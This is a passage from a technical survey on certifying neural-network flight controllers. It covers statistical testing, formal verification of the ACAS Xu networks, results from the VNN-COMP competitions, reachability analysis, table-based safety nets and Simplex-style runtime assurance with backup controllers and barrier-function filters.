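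The case study also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, a camera takes 36,000 an hour, so if misreading any one of them could cause a crash, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times stricter than the hourly limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, and that the certificate no longer holds if operating conditions move outside the tested range.

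### Asking less of the controller

Statistical testing becomes practical when the controller doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety never depends on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure.

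The same reasoning could apply to a learned controller that only recovers an aircraft from a spin. If spins occur once in 100,000 flight hours, a controller that fails in one recovery out of 10,000 causes one accident in a billion hours. Engineers could easily simulate 30,000 recoveries, but they would still have to show that the simulated spins resemble real ones and that the controller cannot take over when the aircraft is flying normally.

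## What can be proved about a network before it flies?

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including dangerous ones that tests might miss. Researchers have tried many verification methods on ACAS Xu because its networks are small and its decision table gives the right answer for every situation it lists.

### The table and the networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace the collision warnings in today's airliners. The designers of ACAS Xu described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model that gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a penalty. A computer solved the model on the ground and stored a score for every advisory in every listed situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

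The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

A table needs an entry for every combination of input values, so it grows quickly with the number of inputs. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the original table is hundreds of gigabytes. A version thinned out by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes of memory.

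Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to reproduce the scores. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and takes the other five inputs. It has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers and outputs five scores, one for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

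Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is not enough for the networks. A network also produces outputs for all the input values between the tested ones, and any of those outputs could be wrong.

### From bounds to a proof

Most verification tools start by calculating limits on what a network can output. Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

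y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

That bound is correct but loose. When *a* is larger, the second ReLU gives zero, and when *b* is larger, the first one does, so y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it adds the maximum values of the two terms, which can't occur together.

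Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The interval from 0 to 2 is too wide to prove this, but a tool can do so by splitting the problem into two cases. The network reduces to y = a − b when *a* is at least as large as *b*, and to y = b − a when *b* is larger. Both formulas are linear, so a computer can find the exact maximum of each, and neither exceeds 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

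Splitting one ReLU gives two cases, and splitting *n* of them can give 2ⁿ. For an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, the figure given in the discussion of coverage. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most experts doubt that one exists.

Better bounds avoid many of the cases. When a ReLU's input *x* ranges from −1 to 1, its output never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

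y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through the network layer by layer. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real ReLUs add up and the bounds become loose again, so the leading tools add branch and bound. If the bound is not tight enough to prove the property, the tool splits a ReLU or the range of an input in two and tries again on each part. It stops splitting a part once it has proved the property there. Small parts are easier to prove because many ReLUs stay on, or stay off, throughout them.

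### The first proofs about ACAS Xu

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues handled networks with 300 hidden units by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property being checked. During the search, it allows values that break the rule linking a ReLU's input to its output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

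If the search succeeds, the result is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
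| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Never "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | All proved |
| "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

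The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is already far away. The mistake was in the property the researchers had written. A proof tool can therefore also expose mistakes in requirements, but someone who understands collision avoidance has to judge whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

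The proofs were slow. The 41 for the first property took about 110 hours of computing.

### What the tools can do now

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

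The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, with the same ten properties and a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Reluplex had presumably already found 36 of those counterexamples. For networks of this size, the computing problem is largely solved.

In another benchmark, from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, networks use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The properties to be proved include monotonicity, meaning the estimate must move in the expected direction when a reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving the property in 45 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 17.

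Image networks are harder to verify. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether any slight change to the pixels of a 32-by-32 colour image can alter the answer of a classifier with a few million weights. The best tool settled 160 of 200 cases, finding a counterexample in 33 of them. The benchmark's designers had left out cases that a simple method could prove, so the tool would probably do better on ordinary images of this size, but an aircraft's camera delivers far more pixels.

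Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer withstood changes of that size for 35.5%.

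The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one faulty answer, meaning one that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one faulty answer and 3,164 correct ones. Agate gave 955 faulty answers, partly because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

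A false claim of proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because checking it would mean searching all the inputs again. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would also help manufacturers, since an authority would then have to trust only the checking program.

### A surprise in Boeing's network

ACAS Xu is unusual in having a table of right answers. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. As they expected, the network always turns its own aircraft away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But they also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance,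 which Cofer lists as unintended behaviour.

Random tests could easily have missed it, since they rarely hit an exact distance. But the finding doesn't show that the aircraft would collide. The aircraft may never get into that position, because the network would have turned it earlier, or it may already be too late for any turn to help. A proof that the network always turns the aircraft in the correct direction also doesn't show that the aircraft turns quickly enough.

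### From the network to the flight

All the properties so far concern the network alone. In the toy height-holding network, engineers can prove that the command never exceeds 5.7 degrees while the height error stays within 20 metres and the rate of climb within 5 metres per second. A network that always commanded zero would also have this property, but would let the aircraft drift from its target height. To prove that the aircraft stays near the target, engineers need to analyse the closed loop, which combines the network with a model of how the aircraft responds to the elevator and wind.

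Reachability analysis is the usual way to prove such a property. The tool starts from a set of possible states of the aircraft and calculates limits on the commands the network can give in those states. It feeds the states and commands into a model of the aircraft to get the set of possible states one step later. It repeats this for each later step and checks whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state.

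Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single pass through the network. If the height error starts anywhere between −20 and 20 metres and the simplified controller corrects half of it at each step, the real error must lie between −10 and 10 metres after one step and between −5 and 5 after two. Interval arithmetic puts the first correction between −10 and 10 metres, but subtracts it from the error as if the two were unrelated. The calculated range therefore grows to between −30 and 30 metres after one step and between −45 and 45 after two, even though the real error shrinks.

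Better tools track how the correction depends on the error. They describe the sets with more flexible shapes than intervals and cut the starting set into pieces. The calculated set still contains every state that the aircraft can reach, plus some that it can't. If it contains no unsafe state, the proof is valid. If it does contain one, either the aircraft can reach an unsafe state or the bounds are too loose, and engineers have to find out which.

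A proof over 60 steps doesn't cover the 61st. To cover a flight of any length, engineers look for a set of states that the loop never leaves. Suppose each correction shrinks a height error of at most 2 metres to at most 1, and a gust then adds up to 1 metre. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of its target height will stay within 2 metres of it. For more complicated systems, a barrier function can mark the edge of such a set.

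The main obstacle is the number of variables. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the number of points needed for a simple grid check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the height loop's two variables need 10,000 points. A rigid aircraft has 12 variables for position, attitude and motion, which would need 10²⁴ points. Cleverer methods need far fewer, but the computation required still limits them to small problems. The 2026 competition had 12 questions about the safety of control loops, with two to six state variables each. Three tools answered all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

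Closed-loop proofs also exist for collision avoidance. Researchers often work with HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis in 2019 to prove that both systems avoid an intruding aircraft. Christensen and colleagues also cite a later comparison of methods for this task, in which no tool could both settle every question and handle large problems.

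A closed-loop proof covers only the behavior included in its model. If the real aircraft turns more slowly than the modeled one, or the intruder does something the model excludes, the proof doesn't apply to that encounter.

### Proofs about exact numbers

Many verification methods treat a network as a formula with exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds its results. Suppose a network calculates (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, as in the earlier rounding example, for values of *x* between 1 and 3. A tool can prove that the exact result is always at least 1, but in single precision the computer returns 0 for all of these inputs, so the proof doesn't hold for the installed program.

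Normal training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but someone could insert them to hide a fault from a verification tool. In an ordinary network, rounding matters where a property only just holds, for example where two advisories have almost the same score.

Verification tools also round numbers. Reluplex works in double precision because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

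The competition's organisers faced the same problem. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they required inputs to stay exactly within the limits and calculated the outputs with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases.

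Engineers can protect a proof from rounding by adding a margin. One of the ACAS Xu programs that De Albuquerque Silva generated differed from the original network by up to 0.0046. If no score is off by more than that, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 0.0092, so an advisory proved to lead by 0.01 in exact arithmetic would also lead in the program. However, the 0.0046 is a measurement, and a complete proof would need a guaranteed limit for all inputs. The margin also can't help at the boundary between two advisories, where the lead falls to zero, so engineers have to show that either advisory is acceptable near the boundary.

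### Checking the whole table

The ACAS Xu properties cover only the situations that someone thought to specify. The table is a much stronger specification because each entry gives the right advisory, and a computer can check the network against every entry.

A design called a safety net uses this comparison. Before flight, a computer runs the network on every entry in the original table and copies the entries the network gets wrong into a small correction table. In flight, the program looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination matches the original table at every entry, however bad the network is, but a worse network needs a larger correction table.

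Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.) The correction tables hold roughly 7,500 entries for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS.

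This design makes training variance almost harmless. Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the best. Choosing the best doesn't inflate the score here, because the check covers every entry. If engineers retrain a network, they repeat the check and build a new correction table. They can also run the check on the avionics computer, so that it includes that computer's rounding instead of assuming exact arithmetic. On the researchers' workstation, VCAS took about 46 microseconds per answer, so checking all 36.5 million entries would take less than half an hour.

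The memory savings are less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, which makes the safety net about 860 times smaller for HCAS and 18 times smaller for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Listing only the best advisories in a fixed order, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets use.

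The researchers estimate that a more compact correction table would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. They also calculate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, and a plain list of that size would be too large for current avionics. Compression would be much more useful there if the networks still got most of the entries right. Nobody has shown yet that they would, and the researchers present their work as a demonstration of the method.

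### Between the entries

An aircraft's situation almost never matches an entry in the table exactly. In HCAS, the listed bearings are 9 degrees apart, and most of the listed distances between 5,000 and 21,000 feet are 2,000 feet apart. The safety net therefore rounds each situation to the nearest entry, so a bearing of 4 degrees becomes 0 and one of 5 degrees becomes 9. At a distance of 10,000 feet, rounding the bearing can shift the intruder's assumed position sideways by almost 800 feet.

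The guarantee covers the advisory for the rounded position, but it doesn't show that the same advisory is right for the true position. The original table-based systems instead interpolated between the scores of neighbouring entries, so a safety net that matches the table perfectly can still disagree with those systems between entries.

Engineers could instead give the network the exact readings. The advisories might then be better, but the check would no longer cover them all, because a network that is right at the checked altitudes of 9,000 and 11,000 feet can still be wrong at 10,000. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change, can extend the check to some of the altitudes between entries. If the best score leads by *m* at an entry, and no score changes by more than *L* per foot, the same advisory stays best for at least *m*/(2*L*) feet in each direction. With a lead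 of 0.4 and a limit of 0.001 per foot, that distance is 200 feet, but entries 2,000 feet apart would need 1,000 feet in each direction to cover every altitude between them.

In 2021, Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net that used proofs to cover the space between table entries. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, Damour's team divided the situations into 304,000 boxes with table entries at their edges. For each box, a tool tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. It used bound propagation first, then slower tools such as Reluplex on the boxes still undecided. Boxes without a proof went into the correction table. The networks agreed with the original table in about 95% of cases.

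This guarantee is stronger because it holds for every value inside a box. Proving it took much more computation, and the researchers limited it to one pair of speeds and to aircraft that had already lost their vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues covered all the time values in their two systems by checking single points, and they leave continuous ranges for later work.

Both guarantees assume the table is correct. If the model used to build the table underestimates how sharply intruders turn, a network that copies the table perfectly will give the same bad advice.

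### Which functions can engineers specify?

Cofer thinks neural networks could support functions up to level A, the most critical, if they read only a few sensor values with known ranges. Such networks often replace an existing table or set of equations, and engineers can compare the network with the original by proof or by very dense testing.

A small controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such original to compare it with, so proofs about it cover only the properties that someone has specified. Boeing's network satisfied one reasonable rule and broke another, and there may be other rules that nobody has written down.

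Cofer says neural networks are strongest at perception but also hardest to verify there, because the networks are large and lack requirements. Researchers therefore prove the more modest claim that a network's answer stays the same when a particular image changes a little. The changes can be extremely small. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera has moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

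Another approach, used in a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing by camera, replaces the camera with a second network that generates the images. This generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for verification tools. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the stated limits. Real cameras also record puddles, glare and other vehicles, and the proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce.

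Air combat is difficult even when the sensor readings are simple numbers, because no table lists the right manoeuvre, which depends on what the opponent will do next. Engineers can still specify a minimum height or a minimum distance from the other aircraft, but to prove that a learned controller respects such limits, they would have to consider every manoeuvre the opponent could fly.

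## Can a simpler, certified controller keep a learned one safe?

A simpler, certified controller can keep a learned one safe if the system detects the hazard in time and the simpler controller can still avoid it. To enforce a minimum height in air combat, engineers can let the network fly and have a second controller take over when the aircraft gets too low. This method, called runtime assurance, doesn't require them to prove anything about the network's manoeuvres. The safety nets in the previous section also overrule a network, but they rely on a table of right answers and a check before flight. Runtime assurance doesn't need the table because it monitors what the aircraft is doing.

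### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

For example, suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that may contain mistakes and a slow one that somebody has proved correct. The computer runs the fast program, checks the result, and runs the slow program if the check fails. The final list is always in order, even though nobody has verified the fast program.

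In a vehicle, the fast program corresponds to the learned controller, and the slow one to a simple backup controller that engineers can verify by conventional means. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the control surfaces.

A flight controller is harder to safeguard than a sorting program because a bad command does its damage later, and the computer can't undo a dive the way it can discard a badly sorted list.

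### Switching while the backup can still recover

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues point out that a backup controller can guarantee safety only from some starting states, which engineers call the recoverable region. The system has to switch to the backup while the vehicle is still inside that region.

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second, and the backup's pull-up takes half a second to take effect. The aircraft falls 50 metres in that time. If the pull-up then gives a net upward acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, the aircraft falls another 100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres before it stops sinking. The backup must therefore take over at a height of at least 217 metres.

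No fixed height would work well as a threshold. At a sink rate of 20 metres per second, the same calculation gives only 17 metres, so a monitor that always switched at 217 metres would prevent a lot of safe flying.

The calculation also assumes that the aircraft keeps sinking at the same rate during the half-second delay. If the learned controller accelerates the descent at 10 metres per second squared in that time, the aircraft needs 235 metres. A well-designed monitor allows for this. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, the switching logic checks at every step whether the untrusted controller could take the vehicle out of the recoverable region before the next check. If it could, the backup takes over at once.

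Engineers also have to know how well the backup performs. If a heavy load cuts the upward acceleration from 30 to 20 m/s², the aircraft needs 300 metres to stop its descent. If the monitor still switched to the backup at 217 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground at 58 metres per second.

A backup controller that can recover the system from more states lets the learned controller act more freely. *Safe Controller Synthesis using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing backups that have the largest possible safe region and are guaranteed to recover the system in time. To save computing time, the system switches between backups that run at different rates.

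### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex system hands over control completely. A safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe, and many filters use a control barrier function to calculate it. This is a number, *h*, that engineers define to be positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. The inequality lets the safety margin shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second. As *h* approaches zero it has to shrink more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

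For the diving aircraft, *h* can be the height that would be left over after an immediate full pull-up, which is the present height minus (sink rate)² ÷ 60. With γ = 0.5 per second and a sink rate of 100 metres per second, the inequality requires an upward acceleration of at least 30 × (1 − h/200):

| Height | Margin *h* | Least upward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 367 m | 200 m | 0 m/s² |
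| 317 m | 150 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 267 m | 100 m | 15 m/s² |
| 167 m | 0 m | 30 m/s² |

If the learned controller already commands enough, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it raises the command to the minimum. The correction starts early and gently, while a Simplex backup would wait and then pull up hard. (The table ignores the half-second delay, for which a real filter would need an extra margin.)

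*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) applied such a filter to a simulated uncrewed aircraft. The filter limited the bank and pitch angles to 30 degrees and limited how fast the aircraft could rotate about each axis. At every step, a small optimisation found the aileron, elevator and rudder positions that were closest to the commanded ones while satisfying all five limits. A conventional controller without the filter exceeded the bank limit. The complete system stayed within the limits, but twice lost tracking accuracy as a result.

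In the experiment, the learned part and the filter also worked against each other. The learned part has fixed weights, but it still adapts online by continually updating its estimates of how the aircraft differs from its model. When the filter changed a command, the learned part worked to cancel the change as if it were another disturbance, and its estimates grew until they hit their preset limits. Raguse and colleagues solved this by including the filter's corrections in the motion that the learned part is meant to match.

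The guarantee assumes known bounds on the difference between the model and the aircraft, and on how fast that difference changes. A filter also can't help if the correction it calculates exceeds what the control surfaces can deliver.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. The first version covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a "complex function" that nobody can fully verify. Trusted monitors compare the aircraft's behaviour with those limits, and a trusted switch selects a recovery function when the aircraft is about to cross one. An input manager checks the sensor data that these parts receive. The standard applies to neural networks and to any other software too complicated to verify by the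 usual methods.

The best evidence from service comes from a system that guards against human error, the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the pilot has not reacted by the last safe moment, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016.

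That record shows that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from a controller nobody can verify, but a learned controller might need rescuing more often than a human pilot does. Pilots rarely dive at the ground by mistake, whereas a learned controller that earns reward for flying low might approach the limit on every flight. If the backup fails in one recovery out of 10,000 and the learned controller needs rescuing once per flight hour, the aircraft will crash about once every 10,000 flight hours.

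Cofer and his colleagues applied the F3269 design to a neural network that used camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). They added several kinds of monitor and generated some of the critical software from formal specifications. In their demonstration, the system stayed safe even when the network had defects. This shows that the design can work, but a demonstration like this doesn't measure how often it would fail.

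He and Schumann also combine a camera-based taxiing network with a runtime monitor and link their analysis to EASA's assurance objectives. Taxiing suits the approach because the aircraft can usually stop.

### Where the certification burden goes

If a learned controller alone could cause a catastrophe, it needs design assurance level A, which nobody knows how to achieve for a large network. Adding an independent backup can lower the level it needs. ARP4754A, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, lets engineers assign different levels to independent parts when a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. If one part is developed to level A, the others may go down to level C.

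Engineers still have to do the level A work, but they do it on the monitor and the backup, which suit it. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) point out in *AFE 87 Final Report* that developers can build both under existing guidance, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Their report gives the conclusions of a project that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The pull-up calculation above takes a few lines of code, and an engineer can trace each line to a requirement.

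The missing specification is still a problem for the learned part at level C, because the workaround that Dmitriev and colleagues proposed, described in the first section, works only at level D. ARP4754A allows level D for the learned part when the worst outcome is hazardous instead of catastrophic and the backup takes level B. For a catastrophic hazard, the certification authority would still have to accept other evidence in place of low-level requirements. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that the aviation literature contains relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture should affect its safety requirements.

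The lower level also depends on the monitor and backup failing independently of the learned controller. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one in a million of those mistakes. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion hours. But if one dangerous mistake in a hundred comes from a bad sensor reading that also causes the monitor to miss the mistake, the system fails once in 100,000 hours, and improving the backup's software makes no difference.

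Redman and colleagues therefore insist that the monitor and backup have their own sensors, power and computing resources, and that only trusted components control the switch. This separation adds weight and cost. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the network and the trusted components on one chip and separate them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The network runs under an ordinary operating system in one part, while the monitor, the backup and the connections to sensors and motors are in the other. If the network's output arrives too late, the system can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the backup, which also deals with the unpredictable timing discussed earlier. The team tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. An aircraft would still need protection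 against a failure of the chip itself.

A backup that seldom runs can also break without anyone noticing. Redman and colleagues say such hidden faults need to be handled carefully, for example with regular checks.

### Hazards without an escape

An aircraft in flight can't brake to a stop like a car, so its backup needs a manoeuvre that leads somewhere safe. Climbing works near the ground if the engine is running and nothing is overhead. During an engine-out landing, there may be no safe alternative to continuing, and a monitor that detects a bad approach at 20 metres can do little about it. Redman and colleagues require the backup to be good enough for every expected situation. In cases like these, engineers may have to meet that requirement with a backup almost as capable as the learned controller, which would lose the simplicity that made the backup easy to certify.

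Damage during a flight can shrink the recoverable region. For example, an aircraft with a jammed elevator may not manage the pull-up that the monitor relies on. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a monitor that measures how far the vehicle deviates from its expected behaviour, and a backup that tolerates certain physical faults. The system can then switch to the backup when the vehicle behaves strangely, even if it is not yet near a limit.

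### Hazards that the monitor cannot see

A terrain monitor won't prevent a collision with a crane that is missing from its map. Monitoring is hardest when the learned part does something conventional software can't. If a network detects people on a runway, a simple program can't check its answer, because one that could find people would make the network unnecessary. AVSI, the research cooperative behind the *AFE 87* project, asked in its 2020 announcement of the report whether Simplex monitors could work for every application of machine learning. Redman and colleagues concluded that these monitors could maintain safety only if the system can detect and stop dangerous behaviour quickly enough.

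One suggestion for functions without a conventional check is to use monitors that examine the learned component's internal data. A monitor that checks every step before the next one begins can slow the system down, while one that runs in the background takes longer to find an error. The diving aircraft descends another 10 metres for every extra tenth of a second.

Engineers can also check for unfamiliar inputs, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. One method trains a second network to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds images like those in its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error serves as a warning. Engineers choose how large the error must be to trigger an alarm. At ten images a second, a false alarm on one image in a thousand means 36 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold causes fewer alarms but misses more unfamiliar images.

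This second network is also learned, so it lacks a specification just as the first does. It can reconstruct a strange image well by chance, or fail on the same images as the network it monitors. Nesti and colleagues mention such detectors as an option for later work. They also advise developers who use a learned estimate of the recoverable region to certify that network somehow before relying on it.

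A reasonable compromise is to let the detector trigger the backup but never to treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. A missed warning then leaves the system no worse off than having no detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want learned components to report "unknown" when conditions fall outside their stated assumptions. They still include a Simplex system, so a verified controller can take over.

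### Needless interventions

A monitor has to allow for the worst case, so it will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. An unnecessary intervention can be dangerous if a sudden pull-up takes the aircraft into other traffic, and it gives operators a reason to switch the system off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, so it waits until the last moment to intervene.

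*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce needless braking in self-driving cars. It builds on an earlier design whose safety layer uses a conventional program to detect obstacles with a laser scanner. The developers of that design had worked out how tall an obstacle must be, at each distance, for the program to be certain to detect it. If the learned driver misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

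The researchers made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle in a simulator, and ran each design ten times:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer that also uses learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The earlier design braked for obstacles in the next lane because it had no data on the position of the car's own lane. The new one gets that position from the learned driver and releases the throttle, instead of braking, for an obstacle in the next lane. In a separate simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner, which could then choose a new path before the safety layer braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

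Safety layers normally exclude learned information, but Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use a learned function only if it is independent of the one the layer guards. This rules out any function that feeds the guarded one, because a single fault could then affect both the guarded function and the safety layer. They prove that, when lane detection is correct, the new design protects against missed obstacles as well as the old one did.

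Their definition of independence is weak, though. It requires only that neither function take input from the other, so two functions that use the same camera can qualify, even though fog might disable both. The researchers acknowledge that their design is riskier than the earlier one when both functions fail. They call the increase marginal, but their own formula shows that it can be large. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 10% of the time by itself, a missed obstacle always causes one unless the safety layer acts, and a lane error disables the safety layer half the time. When both functions fail, the chance of an accident is 10% with the earlier design and 55% with the new one. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car.

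### Rapid switching

Near the edge of the recoverable region, control may switch back and forth between the two controllers. The backup pulls the aircraft up, the monitor detects that it is safe again and returns control, the learned controller pushes the nose down, and the backup takes over again. This switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

Engineers can require a larger margin for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. The diving aircraft might switch to the backup at 217 metres and not switch back until it has climbed above 400 metres. Nesti and colleagues also list blending, which mixes the two controllers' commands during the switch. Both methods keep the learned controller out of use for longer.

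### A library of certified controllers

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, avoid the problem by making every possible switch safe. Every tenth of a second, their network chooses one of 81 conventional controllers instead of commanding the simulated quadcopter's motors directly. The controllers differ in how strongly they react.

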